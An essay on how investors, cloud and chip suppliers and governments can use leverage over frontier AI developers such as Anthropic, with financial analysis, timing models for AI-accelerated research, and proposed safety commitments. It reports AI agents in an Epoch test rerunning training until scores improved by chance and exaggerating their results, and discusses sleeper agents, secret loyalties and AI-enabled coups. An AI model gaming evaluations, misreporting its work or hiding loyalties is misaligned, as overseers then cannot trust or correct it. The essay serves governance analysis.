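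For now, customers are paying for the compute Anthropic already uses, and it needs investors mainly to help pay for growth. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

If Anthropic's finances stayed as they were in the third quarter, it would have roughly enough money to cover the $452 billion it is due to pay by the end of 2030. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion and its operating costs were $17.5 billion. Those costs included $9.9 billion for compute and about $3 billion in share-based pay and charges for donations, which used no cash. The remaining costs were about $4.6 billion, which left about $12.4 billion of revenue available for compute. Over 17 quarters,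 that would come to about $210 billion, which together with the $249 billion in hand would make $459 billion.

Anthropic could therefore meet its existing obligations until the end of the decade without growing or raising more money, but it would have almost nothing left for new contracts. It also could not cover the further $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay for compute under agreements without a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A company that wants to stay at the frontier will almost certainly need more compute than it has ordered.

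The largest spending totals are the least useful for judging investors' present leverage. Anthropic's $249 billion would cover about 45 percent of the $542 billion to $567 billion of compute spending reported in October, and 28 percent of the $900.9 billion of obligations in its November filing. But much of the spending is not due for years, and contracts worth $213.8 billion could end early or never start, according to EconoTimes.

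If an investor threatened today to withhold funding, carrying out the threat would do Anthropic little harm, because the company's cash is about three and a half times the $71 billion due within a year. In 2028 or 2029, the harm would depend on the gap between its bills and its income. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, warns that the company could struggle to pay its bills if demand for its products is nearly saturated. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

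### What a refusal would cost

An investor's refusal costs a developer much less than the amount refused if someone else will invest, even when the developer needs the money. Google has promised Anthropic up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, $10 billion buys about 0.77 percent of Anthropic. If Google refused to pay and Anthropic had to sell the shares to another investor at a price 10 percent lower, it would have to give up about 0.85 percent to raise the same amount. The extra shares would be worth about $1.1 billion at the original valuation. If the refusal was certain to stand and cost Google nothing, the bargaining formula would give a concession of about $550 million.

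The refusal would probably cost Google money, though. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) puts Google's stake at roughly 14 percent. If a public quarrel cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose about $18 billion on paper, far more than it could hope to win. Amazon has a similar problem, having booked $16.8 billion of gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A large existing investor has more contact with the developer's executives than a new one, but also more to lose from a dispute.

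An investor has more leverage over a developer if nobody else will invest. A developer that cannot pay its suppliers may also lose its chips, so anyone who offers it money could demand a lot in return. Investors are therefore likely to have the most influence after AI share prices fall, which is also when they are most worried about their own losses and may care least about safety.

Lenders could gain leverage sooner than shareholders, because many of Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy chips and build data centres. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has warned that the capacity it has ordered could arrive late or not at all if such loans become scarce or more expensive. A bank could slow Anthropic down by refusing to lend to a data-centre builder, even though Anthropic has plenty of cash. The bank would lose only the profit on one loan, while a shareholder might lose billions.

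An investor who wants safety commitments should ask for them before the developer has raised its money. That moment has passed at Anthropic, probably for two years or more. OpenAI still relies on private investors, and if it decides to go public, it may need their consent to change its share structure, as Anthropic did. A successful listing could give OpenAI enough cash to do without them for years.

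## How fast each lever weakens as AI capability grows

Anthropic has enough money to meet its contractual obligations until early 2029 even if it earns nothing. An investor who refused it more money today might therefore wait two years before the refusal hurt the company, which by then could have found other investors or become too powerful to pressure. Any lever is useful only while its holder can decide to use it, apply it and hurt the developer before the developer finds a replacement for what is withheld or its AI becomes capable enough to make it too powerful to pressure.

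### The timing rule

Call the acting time A, the replacement time R and the time left T. If the developer starts looking for a substitute as soon as the holder starts to act, the harm lasts for

min(R, T) − A

months, where min(R, T) is the shorter of R and T. Multiplying this by the developer's monthly loss gives D, the threatened loss in the bargaining formula.

In the earlier invented example, the cloud company's tenant would lose $2bn a month without its chips and need six months to replace them. If the contract requires three months' notice, the tenant goes without chips for three months and loses $6bn. If the tenant is also only four months from decisive capability, it goes without chips for only one month before reaching it and loses $2bn. With a 0.8 chance that the cut-off stands, the expected loss is $1.6bn. The cut-off would cost the cloud company $3bn, so the threat is worthless.

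For a law or an order, R is the time the developer needs to escape it, usually by moving abroad. The harm ends sooner if a judge suspends the order. The ranges in this table are the author's own estimates, based mostly on the cases in earlier sections.

| Lever | Acting time | Replacement time | Reasons for the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | 1 to 5 years | 3 to 6 years | SB 53 took one year and the AI Act just over five; a developer would need new sites and power abroad |
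| Emergency order | Days to 1 month | 3 weeks if a court suspends it, otherwise 3 to 6 years | The June export order won undertakings in 18 days; Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the Pentagon's measures |
| Takeover | 2 to 18 months | 3 to 6 years | Officials need legal authority, money and people who can run the company |
| Chips | 9 to 18 months | 3 to 6 years | The developer keeps its existing chips; Huawei needed about three years to recover from losing TSMC |
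| Cloud | Days to 4 months | 2 months to 2 years | Notice periods vary, and so does the amount of spare capacity elsewhere |
| Capital | 6 months to over 2 years | 1 to 12 months | Cash delays the harm, and other investors are usually willing |

Capital often fails the first test regardless of AI capability, because a developer with plenty of cash can find a new investor long before the money runs out. The other levers mostly pass that test today, so their value depends on T.

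Governments can act faster if they pass the necessary laws in advance. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to become enforceable, but the AI Office can now demand documents within weeks. If, before an emergency, Congress passed a law allowing the government to take over an AI developer, officials might need two months to take control instead of a year or more.

### Evidence on the time left

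Nobody can measure T directly. The most useful evidence is about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a developer whose models improve their successors could pull ahead quickly.

The most detailed public study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates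 from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

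Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Its benchmark scores come from well-specified tasks, so they may poorly predict performance on messier work.

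Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress supports the same conclusion. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Expected progress also counts. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its safety document for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the announcement is about where the research is heading. Anthropic had some reason to sound impressive nine days before its shares began trading, but it also had a reason to stay quiet, because meeting the threshold could bring extra safety duties.

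Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If the two normally contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation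 leads to superintelligence within a year.

That extrapolation depends on AI taking over more of the research, and a test by Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that it will. Epoch gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and both exaggerated their results. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it.

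*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

The METR and Epoch AI findings are compatible, because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch AI had the AI work alone on a single problem. AI could double a research team's speed for years without being able to replace the team. But Epoch AI's researchers also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the holder of a lever can't count on a long delay.

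### Whether a shortage of compute would slow it down

In a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without any new chips. Better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same hardware, and these researchers then improve the software further. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

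Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, that researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of compute. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute with thought, for example by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. At an elasticity of 1, extra labour always helps, but below 1, progress has a maximum speed however much labour the developer adds. The table shows the author's calculation for a developer with fixed compute, assuming labour and compute start equally important.

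| Elasticity | Software progress with 10× labour | With 100× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× as fast | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |

The evidence on the true value is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of this kind of model to data from four leading developers. Labour replaced compute easily in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

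The starting point is also uncertain. Developers' compute has grown much faster than their staff, so skilled labour may now be the scarcer input, in which case AI researchers would help more than the table suggests. A discussion of modelling by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, illustrates how AI could instead help less. If half of a researcher's work is something other than coding and can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output.

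METR's result is some evidence against the tightest limits. If Cotra is right that software progress at Anthropic is already two to three times as fast as before, the limit of two in the table's first row is probably too low. But compute could still impose a looser limit. At an elasticity of 0.8, software progress could become up to 16 times as fast, which would leave outsiders very little time despite the limit.

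Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgements by researchers who take the idea seriously, and they assume that AI has already fully automated AI research. The probabilities are still high enough that governments, investors and compute suppliers should plan for a sudden jump in AI capability as well as gradual growth.

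### A ten-year climb and a one-year jump

Consider an invented developer that reaches decisive capability after 120 months in one scenario and after 12 in the other. Its position starts and changes in the same way in both:

- It has enough cash for six months and adds another six months' worth each year. Replacing its main investor would take nine months.
- Replacing its cloud supplier would take 12 months at first. This falls by three months a year as it signs other contracts and builds data centres.
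- Replacing its chip makers would take four years at first. This falls by six months a year as it designs its own chips and new factories open.
- Moving abroad would take five years throughout, and the courts let government orders stand.

The table gives the month from which it is too late to start using each lever.

| Lever | Acting time | Too late in the ten-year climb | Too late in the one-year jump |
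|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 months, rising | Month 6 | Month 4 |
| Cloud | 3 months | Month 36 | Month 9 |
| Chips | 12 months | Month 72 | From the start |
| New statute | 22 months | Month 98 | From the start |
| Takeover | 9 months | Month 111 | Month 3 |
| Emergency order | 1 month | Month 119 | Month 11 |

If AI takes ten years to reach decisive capability, every lever works for the first six months. After that, the developer has enough cash to last until it finds another investor, so an investor's threat to withhold money fails. By month 36 the developer can replace its cloud supplier within the three-month notice period, and by month 72 it can replace its chip makers before their refusal to sell hurts it. Suppliers and investors have therefore lost their leverage four years before AI reaches decisive capability. The government can start writing a new law as late as month 97, and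 a law passed in the early years would still be in force.

In the one-year jump, the levers fail in a different order. It is already too late on the first day for a new statute or a refusal of chips. Officials can begin a takeover only in the first two months. The investor's threat fails from month 4, because the developer then has enough cash to last until it no longer needs any. That leaves outsiders with the cloud contract and emergency orders through month 8, only emergency orders in months 9 and 10, and nothing that works in time from month 11.

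Private holders therefore lose the most leverage in a slow climb, because the developer has time to find substitutes. In a fast jump, the biggest losses fall on anyone who needs a long time to act, including a legislature. The exact months depend on invented numbers, but a government can change some of the quantities they represent. For example, if it could take over the developer in two months instead of nine, it could start as late as month 9 of the jump.

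### How late outsiders might notice

The scenarios assume that everyone knows when the acceleration begins, but outsiders may not. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, and METR published its findings 13 months later, in November 2026. In the one-year jump, a 13-month delay would use up all the time available, and a six-month delay would leave only the cloud contract and emergency orders as usable levers.

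Unreleased models are a large part of the problem. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but not once unreleased models are included. The tests that outsiders can run are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

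A developer's public reports may not give a full picture. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

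These disagreements are small in themselves, but a holder who waits for public confirmation should add the likely delay to the acting time before applying the rule. Anthropic let METR see much more than the law required, though even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

### When outsiders need what the developer has

A lever can also lose its value while there is still time to use it, if its holder comes to depend on the developer. An announcement about cryptography in December 2026 shows how this could happen to a government.

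On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics behind those methods, so they are as old as the methods. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They are restricting access to the findings and will not say how or exactly when they found the flaws. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer federal encryption standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected.

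Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a warning on 2 December that referred to discoveries American companies had disclosed, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. Officials were thus warning the country about a danger that two private companies had found with models nobody else could use.

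A government in that position has more to lose by acting against a developer. If it banned or seized one of the companies, researchers who understood the flaws might leave, and the government might not hear about the next discovery in time. This raises the government's cost, C, in the bargaining formula. Suppose an order would cost a developer an expected $10bn and the government $2bn. The concession would then be $4bn. If losing the developer's help raised the government's cost to $8bn, the concession would fall to $1bn, even though the developer's expected cost would still be $10bn.

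This dependence is probably temporary. The safer standards already exist, and both companies plan to finish adopting them in their own systems in the first half of 2027. The companies made their discoveries separately, so officials who fell out with one could still ask the other. Both also came forward without being threatened. A long series of such discoveries would be more worrying if the government could understand or repair each one only with help from the developer it is supposed to control.

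### What a developer still needs after it leads in software

Outsiders may have more time than the one-year jump allows. The strongest reason is that a developer could lead everyone in software and still depend on outsiders for physical things. Its models run in data centers that need constant electricity. Even if a model designs a better chip, TSMC still has to make the chip on ASML's machines. The developer also needs paying customers, and a country whose courts enforce its contracts and whose banks hold its money.

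In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a feedback loop in AI software from wider loops that also involve chips. If progress needs the wider loops, chip makers and the countries that host them keep their leverage while the developer waits for chip factories to be built. The size of Anthropic's compute contracts suggests the company expects to need a lot of hardware.

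But these purchases show what Anthropic needs to grow, and a developer might be able to make a sudden jump in capability with the chips it already has. A chip maker's refusal would then come too late, as it does in the one-year scenario. Electricity is different because it can be cut off in minutes, and backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. An electricity company would rarely have the right to disconnect a customer that pays its bills, so the ability to cut power quickly adds more to the government's emergency powers than to private suppliers' leverage.

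Because a developer would still need physical infrastructure such as factories, it would probably reach decisive capability some time after AI can do AI research alone, perhaps years. This delay would mostly benefit governments that have both the authority and the practical ability to send officials to a data centre. Investors would gain little from it, because a developer with a large software lead could easily find someone else to fund the factories.

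## Choosing which commitments to demand

A cloud company or an investor may get only one good chance to ask a frontier developer for something. It should judge each possible demand by how much it would burden the developer today, how easily an outsider could check that the developer was complying, and how useful it would still be if the developer reached decisive capability. The demands fall into six groups: information, access, pace, aims, shared control and shared benefit.

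### Information about unreleased models

Outsiders could require a developer to report on the models it uses internally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power in a state. It recommends that developers disclose what their most capable models can do, who is using them, for what, and with how much compute. This disclosure matters most for models that do AI research, because someone could use them to build hidden behaviour into the next generation of models.

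Developers already accept some of these commitments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a legal duty to publish regular risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require these reports at least every six months and give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents.

Reporting every six months is too infrequent if AI capability jumps suddenly. In the one-year jump described in the previous section, outsiders would get one report halfway through and the next when the developer no longer needed those outsiders. They would do better to demand a report within a week of the developer's first internal use of each new model. They would notice a missing report immediately, but could not tell whether a report they received left something out.

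### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can find what its reports omit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have much the same access as employees. Such access takes some staff time and risks leaks. Compliance is easy to check, because evaluators know when someone has shut them out of a meeting or a computer system.

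A developer might still choose a lenient evaluator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, who would not be allowed to have financial ties to the developer. An outsider with enough leverage could insist on choosing the evaluator.

If the developer became dominant, it could dismiss the evaluators. That would warn everyone else, but the warning would help only if a government could still act on it.

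### Pace

Under a waiting period, a developer must wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on 30 November 2026 and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper links Anthropic's shorter period to pressure from investors.

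A wait delays a developer by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the older model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, each day of waiting sets them back half a day. Suppose a developer goes through four such models during the one-year jump. Four 14-day waits would add about a month, and four waits of 60 to 90 days would add four to six months.

The extra time could make some slow levers effective, such as refusing to supply chips. In that example, a refusal was too late even on the first day. With the longer waits, chip makers would have four to six months to start one.

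A developer that delays training alone falls behind its competitors by the length of the delay, so demanding a delay is burdensome unless a law applies it to all of them. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company moved more than 100 people to safety work and, according to The Straits Times, found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

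Evaluators with access to a developer's computers could check when a training run started, but they would find it harder to prove that no engineer had briefly used the new model for coding.

OpenAI made a much larger promise about pace in its 2018 charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

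OpenAI gave up little by making this "assist" promise in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit and AGI seemed distant. OpenAI alone would have decided which project deserved its help and how likely that project was to succeed. No outsider had a clear right to enforce the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention it. By then OpenAI had investors who would have lost heavily if it had stopped competing.

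The promise also would not have restrained OpenAI if OpenAI had been ahead. If another project had been ahead, the promise would have combined two of the main competitors. Forethought warns that outsiders would find it very hard to audit or restrain a single leading project.

### Aims

A developer can publish a document, often called a model spec, that states whom its models serve and what they should refuse to do, and then train the models to follow it. Forethought wants the spec to require models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also wants models that do AI research to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, get around the company's security or give a future model a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty would appear to serve everyone while working for one person or group.

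Publishing such a statement is cheap, but it is hard to prove that a model follows it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, and these might pass ordinary tests. Forethought therefore recommends several further safeguards:

- Independent auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and the record of every change to that code.
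- The developer takes a digital fingerprint of each finished model and stores it in several places, so that people can later detect tampering.
- Different teams control different stages of development, so that no executive can secretly alter a model alone.

These safeguards have gaps. A fingerprint can't reveal a secret loyalty added during training, and technical staff often retrain models for legitimate reasons. Forethought also says auditors need more research on detecting secret loyalties.

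If they worked, though, these safeguards would be very valuable against a dominant developer. Anyone who wanted to misuse the developer's power would probably need its models' help, and the models could refuse without any action by a court or supplier. The developer could train a replacement without the safeguards, so outsiders would still need some way to notice and object.

### Shared control

Under shared control, several parties would have to approve the most serious uses of AI, such as giving models command of weapons, running a model without its safeguards, or changing the rules for models that do AI research. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. It also recommends contracts that let both governments and developers veto especially dangerous projects.

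Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose there are five approvers, and a would-be dictator has a 20 percent chance of corrupting each one. If any three can approve a use, the chance of corrupting enough of them is about 6 percent. Requiring all five reduces it to 0.03 percent. But if each approver has a 10 percent chance of being absent or refusing a legitimate request, a request that needs all five will fail 41 percent of the time, while one that needs three will fail about 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the approvers act independently, which they won't if one person appoints them all.

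Forethought also wants developers to share access to powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. It would make AI's help with strategy widely available, give cyber capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, and have several public bodies supervise military capabilities. But *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, fewer people will need to cooperate to cause serious disruption. Outsiders should therefore ask developers to share the most dangerous capabilities only with named organisations whose use is monitored.

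Sharing control is a large concession because the developer gives up the right to decide alone. Outsiders can easily check that control is shared if they hold something the developer needs, such as part of a cryptographic key required to run the model. A promise to consult them would be a much weaker commitment.

### Shared benefit and open questions

A developer could also promise to share very large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit, before any has a serious prospect of such profits, to donate a portion for the benefit of humanity. The percentage donated would rise with the company's profit as a share of the world's economic output, as in a progressive income tax.

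Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000bn** | **$488bn** |

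The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profit. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its profit reached about $120 billion, roughly one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in November.

The clause is cheap to sign because most companies will never make such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost to a company with a 1 percent chance of making them at about $650 million in present value. (With a discount rate of exactly 10 percent, it comes to about $1.1 billion.) They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause lawful in the United States, where courts judge directors' decisions by what was reasonable at the time. Similarly, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was worth very little, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

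Some people would rather tax the profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that taxes may not be enough if a few developers earn monopoly profits. A company could also evade the clause by moving profits between subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would help, but that the clause probably could not stop a company that deliberately broke it.

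A dominant developer might also settle questions that nobody could later reopen, such as what rights AI systems have, who owns resources in space, or which values future models will pass on to their successors. Outsiders could ask it to promise not to settle such questions alone. To make the promise precise enough to check, they could ask the developer to get consent from named outside bodies before making any decision that a later government could not reverse with reasonable effort. This would let outsiders use their leverage now without first having to agree on the answers.

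### How the demands compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| Group | Cost to the developer today | Ease of checking | Value if the developer becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Low | Medium | Low |
| Access | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Pace | High, or low if competitors wait too | Medium | Low |
| Aims | Low to publish, medium to audit | Low | High, while the safeguards last |
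| Shared control | High | High if outsiders hold keys | High |
| Shared benefit and open questions | Low now, possibly enormous later | Medium for profits, low for open questions | High, if anyone can enforce it |

The commitments that outsiders can get most easily are often the least useful later. Developers give up little by agreeing to reports and evaluators, but these do little good once nobody can act on what they reveal. Shared control would remain useful, but developers have more reason to resist it because it would take away some of the power they would gain from dominance.

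The Windfall Clause seems to break this pattern, since it is cheap now and could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But a developer may sign it cheerfully because it expects either never to earn the profits or to be too strong for anyone to collect them. (The later section on keeping commitments in force deals with this problem.)

Like the power-sharing deals described earlier, shared control is easier to obtain while no one knows who will win. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders should want protection against AI-enabled coups while they do not know who will end up in charge, so outsiders should ask for shared control before Anthropic or OpenAI pulls ahead.

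Information and access are worth demanding early, because outsiders need them to check most other commitments. Without evaluators, nobody could confirm that a developer had observed a waiting period or allowed a proper audit for secret loyalties. But outsiders should not use much leverage to demand what a developer already does. Anthropic has already given evaluators access, so a supplier would gain more by making that access hard to withdraw than by demanding it.

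The right demand also depends on what leverage the party making it has. A fund with a small stake might get only better reports, while a government whose consent a developer needs can ask for a share of control. California and Delaware were in that position with OpenAI in 2025.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how little a widely supported agreement may contain. French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did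 not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The signatories commit most firmly to the measures that demand the least of them. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They accept no waiting period, don't mention secret loyalties, and give nobody outside the developer a veto. Their only reference to shared benefit is a general hope that AI will be "widely available to all".

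One commitment goes further by requiring developers to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, two stages that some existing laws barely cover. But the developer decides when to shut a model down. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

The governments involved could have asked for more. The Netherlands and Japan could have tied their exports of chipmaking equipment to the declaration, but neither did. A company that refused a stronger text would therefore have lost only some goodwill.

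An American agreement signed six weeks earlier had a similar weakness. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. These are more specific than most of the Paris commitments, but they create no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

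Both agreements may still be useful. Officials can quote them when they write laws, and a company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. A government with leverage should treat these promises as a minimum and bargain for the missing deadlines, risk limits and penalties.

### Whether to ask only for safety

Some people think outsiders should demand only safety measures, such as tests, secure computers and shutdown switches, and make no demands about the AI's values. Nobody elected a cloud company to decide whom very capable AI should serve. Governments with very different politics can agree that a model should not escape human control, but might never agree on what it should value. Safety demands are also easier to check, and developers can't dismiss them as someone else's ideology.

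But any rule about control puts someone in control. If outsiders demanded only that models obey their developer and accept shutdown, a model that fully met this standard would also help the chief executive seize power if told to. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter notes that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and handed that person the power, it would be evidence that alignment was working.

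The same commenter thinks such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it. Outsiders who ignore whom a model obeys could therefore fail to get even the safety they wanted.

Outsiders have good reason to ask who can give a model orders, whether it will help someone break the law, and whether it has a hidden loyalty, but much less reason to choose its views on religion or on how people should live. If a pension fund demanded particular views on these subjects, the developer would be right to refuse, and the fund would probably lose the support of other investors who wanted the safety terms.

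## Writing conditions into investment and compute deals

A supplier or investor that has settled on a demand has to write it into a contract. Anthropic's backers have already made billions of dollars conditional on revenue targets, chip deliveries and prompt payment, but none of the terms reported so far depends on whether Anthropic's models are safe.

### The conditions in Anthropic's contracts

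Anthropic filed 33 contracts and other documents with its prospectus in October 2026. They include promises of further money from Google, Amazon and Broadcom, each under different conditions.

According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To get this money, Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies. Google can also postpone part of it if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target, though Anthropic says it has beaten every target so far. Fortune (2026) and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) put the conditional sum at $30 billion. Under the terms Zinner describes, the $20 billion shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside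 the listing. Google did, so only about $10 billion may be left.

Amazon promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, it can collect without suing or waiting for a payment, by withholding money it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

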